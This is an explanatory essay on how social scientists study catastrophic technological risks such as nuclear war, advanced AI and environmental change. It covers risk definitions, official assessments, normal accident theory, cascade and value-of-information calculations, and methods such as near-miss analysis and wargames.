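# Social science research for policy on catastrophic technological risks

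## What are catastrophic technological risks, and why do social scientists study them?

Catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that kills or ruins people on the scale of a continent or the world. Some catastrophic risks are natural, such as a large asteroid impact or a supervolcano eruption. Others are technological, meaning they come from things people build and run. These include the risks from nuclear weapons, advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and environmental change caused by burning fossil fuels and clearing land. Social scientists study technological risks because the probability and size of the harm depend heavily on what people, firms and governments decide.

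Natural risks have fairly steady rates. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a study by the American research institute RAND for the US Department of Homeland Security, estimates that an asteroid about three kilometres wide hits Earth roughly once in 10 million years and that a supereruption occurs about once in 15,000 years. Astronomers and geologists derive such figures from orbits and rock layers, and political events such as elections and arms races don't change them. Nuclear war has no comparable record. The estimates of its likelihood in the 21st century that the study collected range from negligible to more than 80 percent, and the true level can change quickly because human decisions influence it.

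### Catastrophe and extinction

There is no agreed threshold above which a disaster becomes a global catastrophe. In 2022 the US Congress defined global catastrophic risk, in the U.S. Code's title on *Domestic Security*, as the risk of events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". The definition does not specify how much harm qualifies. The scholars Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković proposed a threshold of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, while the Global Challenges Foundation in Stockholm uses a tenth of the world's population, which is now more than 800 million people. *Extinction of the human species* includes both thresholds, which differ by a factor of about 80 in the number of people.

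Defining catastrophes by death counts alone also gives odd results. The influenza pandemic of 1918–1920 passes the lower threshold, but so does cancer, which kills about 10 million people every year. Willis and colleagues inferred that people who use the threshold have new and sudden events in mind. But requiring suddenness would exclude slow damage from climate change, so they kept gradual harms in their assessment and looked at four kinds of consequence: deaths, damage to ecosystems, breakdown of economies and governments, and loss of basic human capabilities such as health and control over one's surroundings.

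Extinction risk is narrower than catastrophic risk. US law uses the term "existential risk" for outcomes that would end the human species. Bostrom's older definition also includes a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, for example under a world government that nobody could remove. In *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguish global catastrophes, after which people can rebuild, from existential ones, after which they cannot.

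Nuclear war could be a global catastrophe without causing human extinction. It could kill hundreds of millions of people directly and billions more through hunger and disorder. The main route to worldwide harm is nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities rises into the stratosphere, blocks sunlight and cools the surface. Willis and colleagues considered an attack with fifty 15-kiloton weapons on each city of at least 10 million inhabitants. Under worst-case assumptions, it would put less than 165 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, compared with between 750 million and 2,500 million tonnes from the asteroid impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs. Willis and colleagues concluded that no plausible use of past or present arsenals would kill everyone, although their summary table lists extinction among the possible consequences.

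People disagree on moral grounds about how much the distinction should matter for policy. Utilitarians, who judge actions by the total well-being they produce, can argue that extinction would also prevent trillions of future lives, so even a tiny chance of it outweighs most other problems. The political scientist Joseph Nye objected that this amounts to a "dictatorship of future generations over the present one". Other critics fear that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from harm that is already happening. Social scientists can study decisions about these risks without settling the dispute, because a war or an environmental collapse that killed hundreds of millions of people would be worth preventing on either view.

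### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Analysts commonly calculate risk as probability times loss. If an event has a 1 percent chance of occurring in a given year and would kill 100 million people, the expected loss is one million deaths a year. A policy that lowered the chance to 0.9 percent would reduce the expected loss by 100,000 deaths a year. Modest improvements in decision-making can therefore be worth a great deal when the potential loss is large enough.

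Analysts further divide the risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability to see where a policy could act. The hazard is the event or process that can do harm. Exposure means the people, property and systems within its reach, and vulnerability means how badly they suffer once it reaches them. Willis and colleagues use the example of a severe solar storm for a related purpose. The storm is the hazard, and nobody can prevent it. Communities are exposed because they depend on electric grids that the storm can damage. A region is less vulnerable if it has spare high-voltage transformers, small local grids and stocks of food. Exposure and vulnerability depend largely on people's decisions, so policy can act on them.

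The simple product has limits, and Willis and colleagues chose not to make probabilities their main result. There is little evidence for several of the risks, and they argued that a table of numbers for such different processes would "submerge more information than it would reveal". The mathematician Martin Hellman, for example, put the chance of nuclear war at around 1 percent a year, with a range from 0.3 to 3 percent. If the yearly chance stayed constant, the probability over a century would be 63 percent, with a range from 26 to 95 percent. A planner can do little with a range that wide, and researchers have had to develop other methods for events without precedent.

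### Where human decisions enter the chain

Physicists understand the direct effects of a nuclear explosion well, but it is uncertain whether anyone will cause one, and how. Governments decide whether to acquire nuclear weapons, how many to keep and what to aim them at. Nuclear war is unusual among catastrophic risks because states openly and deliberately threaten one another with it as an instrument of policy. Their targeting plans affect how much damage a war would do. The United States has said that it would use nuclear weapons only in ways consistent with the law of armed conflict, whereas France and China, which had much smaller arsenals during the Cold War, tended to plan for strikes on an enemy's main cities. Burning cities produce soot that can block sunlight, so one country's choice of targets can affect harvests on another continent. Strategists also disagree about whether to target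 enemy leaders. The threat may deter those leaders, but killing them may leave nobody with the authority to end the war.

With AI, decisions matter even earlier because the hazard itself is still being developed. Developers choose what to build and how long to test it, and competition pushes them to hurry. Exposure grows as organisations give AI systems more influence over infrastructure, finance or weapons. Vulnerability depends on whether operators can still oversee a system and withdraw it when something goes wrong. Willis and colleagues called the likelihood of an AI catastrophe deeply uncertain and linked it to human choices about safety and use. They added that AI could amplify older dangers, including nuclear war and pandemics. Unlike an asteroid, AI also brings benefits, and much of the political argument is about how a government that restricts AI gives some of them up.

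Environmental change builds up from the choices that billions of people and many thousands of firms make about energy, transport and food, for ordinary reasons and under rules set by governments. Decisions about where to build and farm determine exposure, and spending on flood defences or drought-resistant crops reduces vulnerability. Willis and colleagues judged warming of 2°C likely, and catastrophic for some localities and regions but not for the world. They put the probability of warming above 4°C at less than 1 percent and judged that its results could be catastrophic.

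Social science alone cannot locate environmental thresholds, the levels of pressure beyond which damage becomes abrupt or hard to reverse. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh report an argument by Peter Kareiva and Valerie Carranza that the greatest environmental danger lies in ignorance of how tightly linked ecosystems respond to several stresses at once, and that popular stories about greedy corporations lead people to look in the wrong place. Even a perfect account of why governments delay would not show where a threshold lies, so finding it requires the natural sciences.

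Each discipline tends to study particular parts of the problem. Political scientists study why states arm, threaten and bargain, and when they agree on rules. Economists look at incentives, such as those that lead a firm to release a product early or a country to leave emission cuts to others. Sociologists examine the organisations that operate dangerous technology and how harm falls on different groups, while historians use archives to reconstruct what leaders knew and feared during past crises. Psychologists study judgment. Paul Slovic, for instance, has argued that people's response grows more slowly as the number of victims rises, a "psychic numbing" that may lead them to underrate the largest disasters.

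### How the research programmes grew

Nuclear weapons were the first catastrophic technological risk that social scientists studied. In the 1950s RAND, which then worked mainly for the US Air Force, brought together economists, mathematicians and political scientists to study a kind of war that nobody had fought. Albert Wohlstetter led a study of how easily a surprise attack could destroy American bombers on their bases. Thomas Schelling, an economist who spent time at RAND, analysed deterrence as a form of bargaining in which each side tries to shape what the other expects. Herman Kahn asked whether a state could build a "doomsday machine", a weapon designed to kill everyone. This work relied heavily on deducing what a calculating opponent would do. Alexander George, who had also worked at RAND, and Richard Smoke compared such reasoning with case histories in *Deterrence in American Foreign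 Policy* (1974). George also drew other behavioural scientists into the study of nuclear crises.

Study of the subject became more formal in the 1980s, when fear of nuclear war was widespread. The National Academy of Sciences, the leading American scientific society, set up a Committee on International Security and Arms Control in 1980. In April 1986 the Academy held a seminar on crisis management in the nuclear age, where McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser during the Cuban missile crisis, spoke. Notes from the National Academies on the subject cite diplomatic history and psychological experiments, including evidence that people systematically misjudge how others see them. The Academy's advisory arm, the National Research Council, also had a Committee on Contributions of Behavioral and Social Science to the Prevention of Nuclear War. Rusten, Stern and colleagues prepared a publication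 for both committees, and its contributors included the psychologist William Estes, the economist Herbert Simon and the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky.

The behavioural committee's main product was a series of three volumes published between 1989 and 1993. The first, *Behavior, society, and nuclear war* (Tetlock, 1989), started from the position that much of what passed for expert knowledge about preventing nuclear war was no "more than educated opinion". Its chapters reviewed decision-making in crises, security negotiations, public opinion and theories of the causes of war. Tetlock is a psychologist. According to Columbia University's Saltzman Institute of War and Peace Studies, his co-editors included the political scientist Robert Jervis and the sociologist Charles Tilly.

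In 1990 the Academy gave its first award for behavioural research relevant to the prevention of nuclear war. Robert Axelrod won it for using game theory, experiments and computer simulation to study confrontation and cooperation. Schelling won it in 1993, and Jervis won it in 2006 for showing how cognitive psychology can inform strategies for avoiding nuclear war. In 2018 the award went to Etel Solingen, who had linked countries' nuclear choices to their domestic politics and their place in the world economy. The Academy has since renamed the award after William and Katherine Estes. It gave no award in 2019, 2020, 2022 or 2023.

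Environmental research developed in a similar way. In 1992 the National Research Council published *Global Environmental Change: Understanding the Human Dimensions*, which set out a research programme on how human activity drives environmental change and how societies respond. Paul Stern, who co-edited the nuclear series, also edited this report, so the two programmes were linked partly because some of the same people worked on both.

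Research on catastrophic risks as a single class came later. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh describe a series of new institutes, from the Future of Humanity Institute in the early 2000s to a research group on law and governance at Freiburg in 2016. The literature grew from about 10 studies in 2010 to about 150 a year by 2023. AI governance became a recognisable field around 2018, when Allan Dafoe at the Future of Humanity Institute published a research agenda covering competition between developers, international security and the design of institutions. Public funding has been less dependable than the growth in papers might suggest. The Pentagon, for example, ended its social science funding in 2025.

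### How official assessments group the risks

The 2022 law that defined global catastrophic risk also requires the US government to assess it every ten years. Congress listed severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden and severe climate change, and threats from emerging technologies. Each assessment must include, among other things, expert estimates of the cumulative risk over the next 30 years.

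Willis and colleagues carried out the RAND assessment to support this work. They treated AI as the main emerging technology and covered synthetic biology under pandemics. They then grouped the risks by the process behind them. Supervolcanoes and impacts from space are rare natural events. Pandemics, climate change and nuclear war arise from processes that people have lived with for decades or longer but that are changing in character. AI was the only risk they classed as a new human process that had not yet caused a catastrophe.

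Willis and colleagues expected the risk from volcanoes and impacts to stay level or fall over the next decade, and the risk from the other four sources to rise because of human activity. They could not say with any confidence how much the risk from AI would change. They attributed these trends to the pace of technological change, the maturity of global governance, failures of human development that unsettle societies, and interactions among the hazards. Most of these are subjects for social science. They found the direct effects of nuclear weapons well understood, but in 2024 they found little empirical evidence and little rigorous modelling on AI. They recommended making plans where the evidence is adequate and funding research where it is not.

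International bodies have adopted a similar view of causes. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (2023), a briefing note that the International Science Council prepared with the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, traces both opportunities and dangers to how societies invest in infrastructure, political systems, military capacity and technology. The two bodies also commissioned *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review of how such risks are managed.

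Newer lists group the risks differently. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, which the Global Challenges Foundation published in December 2025, has separate chapters on catastrophic climate change and ecological collapse, of which the American law lists only the first. It also has chapters on weapons of mass destruction, near-Earth asteroids and AI in military decision-making. That last heading treats AI as part of how governments decide on war, so research on AI risk partly overlaps with research on the risk of war.

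## Does interconnected technology make this research more valuable?

Links between dangers, such as the one between AI and war, support an argument that social science on catastrophic risk is becoming more valuable. New technology increases the harm that one decision can do, and interconnected technical, economic and political systems spread that harm when a failure in one reaches others. Outcomes then depend more on decisions and institutions, which research can improve.

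Each step is plausible, but the conclusion does not follow from the size of the danger alone, because a larger danger makes research more valuable only if someone can use it.

### Who has argued for each step

As early as 1955, the mathematician John von Neumann argued that new technologies kept expanding the area people could affect, so misuse in any one country threatened the rest. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) discusses his further point that governments could not ban only the dangerous inventions, because useful and harmful techniques "lie everywhere so close together". Von Neumann thought people would have to adapt as they went along.

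*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. In reality, a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. If bombs were that easy to make, a handful of people willing to destroy cities would be enough to ruin civilisation. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make such devastation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

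The danger described in Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" arises from three social conditions: states cannot reliably stop every small group within their borders, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. Interconnection is not one of these conditions, and cheap nuclear bombs would be a disaster even in a world of self-sufficient cities.

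In *Globally networked risks and how to respond* (2013), Dirk Helbing likewise argued that the networks that carry money, goods, people and information can also spread damage. Parts that are harmless on their own can become uncontrollable when tightly coupled. The sociologist Miguel Centeno and colleagues made a similar case in *The Emergence of Global Systemic Risk* (2015), using examples from trade, finance, infrastructure, climate change and public health. In the slides *Global Systemic Risk* (2022), Centeno's group at Princeton acknowledges that the links themselves are old, but argues that the degree of interdependence, the tightness of the coupling, and the speed and scale of the traffic are new. The slides also use the term "polycrisis", a recent name for several crises that interact and make one another worse.

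A local failure can have distant effects. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A* (2016) with Centeno recounts that when a volcano erupted in Iceland in 2010, airlines cancelled flights over Europe for six days, and industries around the world felt the effects. Jan Willem Erisman and colleagues cite floods in Thailand that closed factories and caused a worldwide shortage of computer hard disks. Helbing cites the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when nearly a trillion dollars of market value vanished within minutes and then returned. None of these events was a catastrophe, so the evidence that a cascade (a chain in which one failure causes others) could kill on a continental scale remains mostly theoretical. Erisman and colleagues also report that yearly losses from environmental disasters rose from about 20 billion dollars in 1980 to 150 billion in 2012, but growth in the amount of property at risk could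 explain such a rise without any cascade.

The German sociologist Ulrich Beck stressed the importance of institutions. He argued in *Risk Society* that industrial societies produce the dangers they then have to manage, and later wrote of a "world risk society" in which those dangers cross borders. Helbing cites Beck for the point that technology alone cannot solve problems with a social component, and he attributes many disasters to bad institutional settings rather than bad luck. He quotes the British Academy's reply when the Queen asked why nobody had foreseen the 2008 financial crisis. The Academy said that everyone seemed to be doing their own job properly, but people failed to see how the separate imbalances added up. *Global Governance and Systemic Risk in the 21st Century* treats the crisis as a failure of even sophisticated global institutions.

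Yang and Sandberg (2023), in *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*, come closest to making the full argument. They hold that the outcome of many risks depends on how well human groups perform, so knowledge about groups helps against several dangers at once. Their evidence includes experiments in which small groups worked on many kinds of task. A single factor explained 43 percent of the differences in performance, and the way members interacted mattered more than their individual skill. But small groups in a laboratory differ greatly from a cabinet in a crisis, and Yang and Sandberg acknowledge that the research does not yet offer step-by-step guidance.

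### Normal accidents

The American sociologist Charles Perrow explained how links between a system's parts can turn small faults into disasters. His normal accident theory holds that certain systems will produce major accidents however carefully people run them. Nathaniel Cooke explains in an introduction to risk research that "normal" here means built into the system, not frequent.

A system has high interactive complexity when one part can affect many others, often along routes that the operators cannot see or understand. It is tightly coupled when a change in one part quickly changes another, with little slack between them. Complexity lets small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling means the damage spreads before anyone works out what is happening.

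The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which prompted Perrow's work, involved both. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took this to mean it had closed. They misread the state of the reactor and cut back the emergency cooling, and within hours part of the core had melted. Each fault was minor, and blaming the operators would overlook the control panel design that misled them.

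Complexity and tight coupling don't always occur together. Perrow regarded dams as tightly coupled but simple, and universities as complex but loosely coupled. A university department can make a strange decision without quickly disrupting the others. Nuclear plants are both complex and tightly coupled.

Perrow recommended fewer hidden interactions, clearer information for operators, and buffers that allow more time to respond. He also argued that complex systems need decentralised control, so that the people on the spot are free to deal with odd local failures, while tightly coupled systems need central control, so that the response is fast and uniform. An organisation that runs a system with both properties cannot fully meet both needs, and Perrow concluded that society should abandon some of these systems altogether.

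Critics call the theory vague, hard to test and fatalistic. Researchers who study "high-reliability organisations", such as air traffic control, found that some groups run hazardous systems with few accidents. They attribute this to deferring to expertise and routinely looking for small problems. The political scientist Scott Sagan later tested the two views on American nuclear forces. Neither side thinks safety equipment is enough. Extra safeguards add new parts that can fail, and they sometimes encourage managers to run the system faster.

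Perrow's theory supports the claim that institutions matter, but it changes which decisions deserve study. Operators have little control over a system accident once it begins, while the people who chose the design, set the pace and decided whether to build the system had much more. Helbing reaches the same view from his work on crowds. Above a certain density, people are pressed together and their small movements add up to waves that knock people over, even though nobody is pushing on purpose. Limiting the number of people who enter the space can prevent this, but policing their behaviour cannot.

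### What a cascade does to the value of prevention

A simple calculation shows why links might raise the value of good decisions. Suppose each failure causes R further failures on average. One initial failure then causes R more, those cause R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R).

The expected total is 2 failures when R is 0.5 and 10 when R is 0.9. If every failure does equal damage, preventing the first one avoids five times as much expected damage in the more tightly linked system.

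The value of loosening the links rises even faster as R increases. Lowering R from 0.5 to 0.4 prevents about a third of a failure per cascade, while lowering it from 0.9 to 0.8 prevents five. That favours research on how to design and regulate systems over research on how to avoid particular mistakes. Accurate measurement also matters more, because an analyst who estimates R at 0.8 when it is really 0.9 will expect half the true damage. At an R of 1 or more, the expected number of failures has no finite value, and unless the cascade dies out by luck, it continues until there is little left to fail.

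The formula assumes that R stays constant, but Helbing argues that it often rises as the damage grows. He illustrated this with a computer simulation of an infection on a grid of 2,500 points, most of which have four neighbours. An infected point passes the infection to each neighbour with probability 0.08 per step and recovers with probability 0.4 per step, so it stays infected for 2.5 steps on average. R is therefore roughly 4 × 0.08 × 2.5, or 0.8, and one additional long-distance link raises it to 1. But recovery costs money, which only healthy points supply. Once the money runs out, no point recovers and the infection spreads explosively.

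Helbing concluded that the time to stop a cascade is at the beginning, when the damage is small and may not look threatening. This is good advice if people can distinguish the start of a cascade from the many small failures that lead nowhere. The simulation shows that a mechanism is possible, but not how close any real system is to the point where recovery fails.

### The value of information

Preventing a failure and doing research are different things, and the link between them is the value of information: the expected gain from deciding with a piece of knowledge rather than without it. Knowledge that could not change anyone's choice has no value in this sense, however interesting it may be. For research on catastrophes, a rough version is

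value = chance that the research changes a decision × resulting fall in the probability of catastrophe × loss.

Suppose a government can afford only one of two safeguards against the catastrophe in the earlier example. One would slightly reduce the yearly chance of the catastrophe, saving 100,000 expected lives a year, and the other would do nothing. If officials have no idea which one works, they choose correctly half the time and save 50,000 lives a year on average. A study that showed them which one works would be worth another 50,000 lives a year. If they were already 90 percent sure, and their confidence was justified, the study would change their choice only one time in ten and would be worth 10,000. Research is worth most when the people deciding are unsure and willing to act on the answer. If the unsure government acted on such studies only one time in a hundred, the study's value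 would fall from 50,000 to 500.

In the formula, interconnection affects the size of the loss. If tighter links make the loss five times as large, the research becomes five times as valuable, provided the other two factors stay the same. But links may also make systems harder to understand, which lowers the chance that a study finds anything useful. If that chance fell to a fifth of its former level, it would cancel the gain. The debate over the argument is largely about whether the other factors fall as the loss grows.

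No author has filled in the whole formula for social science, but Clancy's attempt to value science in general shows how hard that would be. He weighed the benefits of faster science for health and income against the danger that it would help people engineer deadly viruses. If there is no risk of ending civilisation, faster science is worthwhile in his model as long as the new dangers add less than about 0.15 percent to yearly mortality. Once the model includes that risk, the answer depends heavily on whose forecasts one believes. In the forecasting tournament that he used, subject experts' estimates implied a yearly extinction risk 140 times as high as that implied by the estimates of generalists with good forecasting records. Evidence that settled this disagreement would be extremely valuable, if anyone could obtain it.

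### Do links spread harm or absorb it?

Links also help places cope with disasters. A region whose harvest fails can buy food elsewhere, and a damaged city can bring in repair crews. Economists had long disagreed about whether dense links make a banking system safer in the same way. In *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015) built a model in which dense links make the system safer or less safe depending on the size of the shock.

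The banks in the model lend to one another and invest in projects. Each must pay outside creditors, such as depositors and employees, before it repays other banks. When a project returns too little, the bank has to sell assets at a loss. If the sale doesn't raise enough, the bank defaults, which may cause its lenders to default too. Acemoglu and colleagues compared patterns of lending. In a ring, each bank owes everything to one other bank. In a complete network, each bank's debts are spread equally over all the others. For small shocks, the ring is the most fragile pattern and the complete network the most stable. For large shocks, the complete network becomes fragile too, and a system of clusters with few claims on one another does much better.

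A simplified example shows why. Suppose a bank fails owing 10 million dollars, and every other bank can absorb a loss of 2 million. If a single bank had lent the whole sum, it would fail too. Ten equal lenders would lose 1 million each and survive. If the failed bank owed 30 million, ten equal lenders would lose 3 million each and fail. If only three banks in one cluster had made the loans, those three would fail and the other seven would be safe. Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England had earlier called such networks "robust-yet-fragile".

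This is a serious objection to any general claim that more links mean more danger. But catastrophes are by definition large shocks, and for large shocks the model supports the argument. It also explains why experience can mislead, since a densely linked system absorbs small shocks and appears safe until a shock exceeds what it can bear. Outside help has a similar limit, because it depends on some places remaining unharmed.

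The result doesn't automatically carry over from banks to other systems. Acemoglu and colleagues note that in their related work on supply links between industries, the chance of a large downturn depended on how unevenly the links were distributed, not on their density. In a simulation by Helbing, agents played a game in which each gains by exploiting the others, although all would do better by cooperating. Adding links raised the share who cooperated up to a certain density, then lowered it. These agents followed fixed rules, and people may not. Still, a regulator deciding whether to cut or add links has to study the particular system, which is a reason for research.

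The argument also applies to some risks more than others. The direct deaths in a nuclear war depend little on how connected countries are. Connection matters more for the hunger that follows, when lost harvests and disrupted trade affect countries that were not bombed. The case for research on nuclear weapons would therefore be strong even if the world were no more connected than in 1960.

### Can researchers understand systems this complex?

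A deeper objection is that social outcomes may be too unpredictable for research to help. Some of the best evidence comes from the Fragile Families Challenge, a study unrelated to catastrophe. In it, 160 teams tried to predict how American children were doing at age 15 from information about their lives up to age 9. They had 12,942 pieces of information per child and modern machine-learning methods, but the best predictions were only slightly better than a simple benchmark. For school grades, the top model scored 0.19 on a scale where 0 means guessing the average for everyone and 1 means perfect prediction.

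Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families to find out why. They separated learning error from irreducible error. Learning error is the gap between the model's estimate and the true average for children who look alike in the data, and more data or better methods can reduce it. Irreducible error arises because children who look alike still turn out differently, and no method can remove it without different information. One boy, Charles, had grades far below the prediction for a reason that no survey at age 9 could have recorded. He spent that term attending an online school from the basement, where he played video games.

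If researchers cannot predict a teenager's grades, they are unlikely to predict what a president will do in a crisis six years from now. In a paper for the International Risk Governance Council, Helbing (2010) claimed that complex-systems methods allow people to "anticipate, avoid, or mitigate systemic risks". Three years later, he wrote that prediction seems possible only over short periods and in terms of probabilities, and that even all the data in the world would not allow anyone to forecast the future. He kept the more modest claim that researchers can determine the conditions under which a system is prone to cascades.

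That reply is largely convincing. A building inspector can require fire doors without knowing which house will burn, and a bank supervisor can demand larger reserves without knowing which bank will fail. Lundberg and colleagues' distinction also supports the reply, because a policy that improves the average outcome is worth having even when individual outcomes vary widely.

The reply is weaker for a catastrophe that would happen once. Inspectors learned which rules work from thousands of fires, but researchers have no comparable record of nuclear wars. Helbing adds that in strongly coupled systems, the sizes of failures can follow a distribution so dominated by rare, enormous events that it has no meaningful average. The loss term in the value formula would then have no definite expected value. In practice, deaths cannot exceed the world's population, so an average exists, but it depends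 almost entirely on the largest events, for which there is the least evidence. Researchers can still identify changes that would make a cascade less likely, but they have much less basis for estimating the size of the reduction.

### Would engineering be a better investment?

Even if interconnection makes prevention more valuable, engineers might provide it more cheaply than social scientists. Many of Helbing's own remedies are technical. He recommends backup systems that work on different principles from the main one, so that the same fault cannot disable both. He also recommends limits on the size of a system and weak points that break first and isolate the damage, as a fuse does in an electrical circuit. Devices like fuses work even if nobody understands the politics of the organisations that use them.

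But somebody has to decide to install the fuse and pay for it. Helbing observes that designers and operators of the financial system often neglected such precautions although the logic was well known. He blames part of this on financial contracts that let firms pass their risks to others and so encouraged them to take more. Spare capacity also costs money every year and is rarely needed, so organisations are tempted to cut it. Economists, sociologists and political scientists can study why organisations do this and which rules or incentives would stop them. Engineering and social science are therefore partly complements, and a better safety device can raise the value of knowing how to get people to use it. How far this holds surely varies, and social science adds little where one agency can simply order a technical fix.

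Helbing's solution was a "Global Systems Science" that would combine the natural, engineering and social sciences, with large simulations in which governments could try out policies. The *World Social Science Report 2013* (2013) similarly states that environmental and other crises "must be understood together in order to be addressed together". The existing disciplines are poorly set up for this. Galaz (2014) feared that the social sciences were becoming too specialised to keep in touch with risks that interact. If he is right, interconnection may raise the value of research that combines disciplines, which universities rarely produce, but add little to the value of most of their existing work.

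Research can also change decisions for the worse. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue in *Democratising Risk* that studying existential risk could backfire by increasing other catastrophic risks. For example, Bostrom writes that a general defence against inventions that let individuals kill millions would require real-time worldwide surveillance, and a government that built such a system could use it to crush its opponents. In the formula, the fall in the probability of catastrophe would then be negative, so a larger loss would make the research more harmful.

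## How can a catastrophe that has not happened be studied?

The United States dropped nuclear weapons on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and no state has used one in war since. Researchers who want to know how likely a nuclear war is, or what would make it less likely, therefore have almost no cases to count, and they have none for a catastrophe caused by AI. They can learn a little from the absence of disasters. They also study things that precede or resemble a disaster, or ask well-informed people for their judgment.

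### What 81 years without nuclear war can show

Suppose that the chance of nuclear use in war is the same every year, call it p, and that one year has no effect on the next. The chance of getting through the 81 years from 1946 to 2026 without nuclear use is then (1 − p)^81. By convention, statisticians reject a value of p if it gives the observed record a chance of less than 5 percent. Solving

(1 − p)^81 = 0.05

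gives p = 0.036. At 95 percent confidence, the record rules out only yearly probabilities above about 3.6 percent. That is a weak result, since a risk of 3.6 percent a year would bring a more than 97 percent chance of nuclear use within a century.

The record also gives little help in distinguishing between the lower values. If the yearly chance were 1 percent, the probability of 81 years without nuclear use would be 44 percent, and if it were 0.1 percent, the probability would be 92 percent. Someone who first thought these two values equally likely should now favour the lower one by only about two to one. Ruling out a yearly chance of 1 percent would take about 300 years without nuclear use, and ruling out 0.1 percent would take about 3,000.

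The assumptions that the risk is constant and that the years are independent are both doubtful. The risk has surely changed over time. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (Scouras 2019) recounts that President Kennedy put the chance of the Soviets going to war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. If the lower figure was right, and a war would have turned nuclear, a few days in October carried as much risk as 40 years at 1 percent a year. The number of states with nuclear weapons has also grown from one to nine since 1946. The years are not independent either, because leaders learn from frightening episodes, and a first use of nuclear weapons would change the chance of a second.

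The historical record is also a biased guide to extinction risk, because only survivors can examine it. A species will always find that it has never gone extinct, however great the danger was. The bias is smaller for nuclear war, because many people would survive to record it.

The historical record is more useful as evidence against very high estimates of risk. In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin put the chance of a nuclear terrorist attack on an American or European city at 20 percent a year. If the chance had been 20 percent every year since then, the chance of no attack by 2026 would have been under 2 percent.

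### Near misses, crises and models

A near miss is an event that could have led to catastrophe but did not. One of the most serious became public only in 2002. *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Scouras, 2021) describes how American ships dropped depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface during the Cuban missile crisis. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, reportedly ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. Soviet procedure required three senior officers to agree, and one of them, Vasili Arkhipov, persuaded Savitsky to surface instead.

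Researchers can use a case like this to identify a path to war that planners had overlooked and the safeguard that closed it. They cannot use it to determine how often such incidents happen, because governments keep many of them secret, or how close this one came to war. Twenty-six years later, Kennedy's adviser McGeorge Bundy put the risk in the crisis at no more than 1 in 100. Scouras writes that the submarine incident could support either man's estimate, depending on how one interprets it. Researchers also tend to choose dramatic cases, so they can easily miss how often the same safeguard worked unnoticed.

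Lesser crises are common enough for statistics. Political scientists can compare hundreds of them and ask which features go along with escalation. Risk analysts then break the path to catastrophe into steps and multiply:

yearly chance of nuclear use = crises per year × chance that a crisis leads to nuclear use.

The archives give a fair idea of how often crises occur, but the chance that one leads to nuclear use is hard to estimate because none has. Suppose there had been 20 serious nuclear crises since 1946, all of which ended without nuclear use. By the same calculation as before, that would rule out only chances above 14 percent per crisis, or about 3.4 percent a year, so counting crises alone adds little. Analysts can learn more only by dividing the path to nuclear use into smaller steps that do sometimes happen, such as alerts, shots fired and soldiers killed. The chance of the last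 step must always be estimated by judgment. Martin Hellman, whose overall estimate was around 1 percent a year, put the risk from a crisis of the Cuban type at between 1 and 2 in 1,000 a year. The data also omit crises that leaders avoided because they expected them to go badly.

Researchers can use formal models to work out what follows from stated assumptions. In first-strike stability analysis, they use such models to find when a government that fears attack would gain by attacking first. In a simplified version, the government expects to lose 100 million people if the enemy strikes first, but 60 million if it strikes first itself, because its attack would destroy some of the enemy's missiles. If it waits, and the chance of an enemy attack is q, its expected loss is 100q million, so striking first looks better when q is above 0.6. If the enemy then moves its missiles onto submarines, so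 that the government would lose 95 million people even after striking first, the threshold rises to 0.95.

The model explains why weapons that can survive an attack may calm a crisis, which isn't obvious. It doesn't show what value of q a frightened president would have in mind, or whether he would think this way at all.

### Experiments, wargames and fieldwork

Survey experiments can isolate a cause. Researchers describe a crisis to a large sample, vary one detail at random, such as the number of civilians a strike would kill, and compare the answers. Because chance decides who reads which version, any difference beyond sampling error must come from that detail. Political scientists have used the method widely to study public support for nuclear strikes. It measures stated preferences about an imaginary case. The respondents are usually members of the public, who have no say in a launch,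 and they answer alone in a few minutes.

Wargames add interaction between teams of players, who act as decision-makers in a simulated crisis and respond to each other's moves. This can produce misunderstandings that nobody scripted, and observers can hear the reasoning behind each move. But games take many people's time, so researchers usually have few runs to compare. The designer's choices also limit what can happen, and players know that nobody will die. A game can show that a path to war is possible, but it provides little evidence of how likely that path is.

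In fieldwork, a researcher spends weeks or months inside an organisation that runs something dangerous, watching how people handle faults and asking them about it. This is the best way to find out how far daily practice has drifted from the written procedure. But as the dispute between Perrow and the high-reliability researchers shows, an observer would struggle to tell whether a plant that has run safely for years is well managed or has just been lucky so far. The organisations of most interest, such as missile units and AI companies, also decide which researchers to let in.

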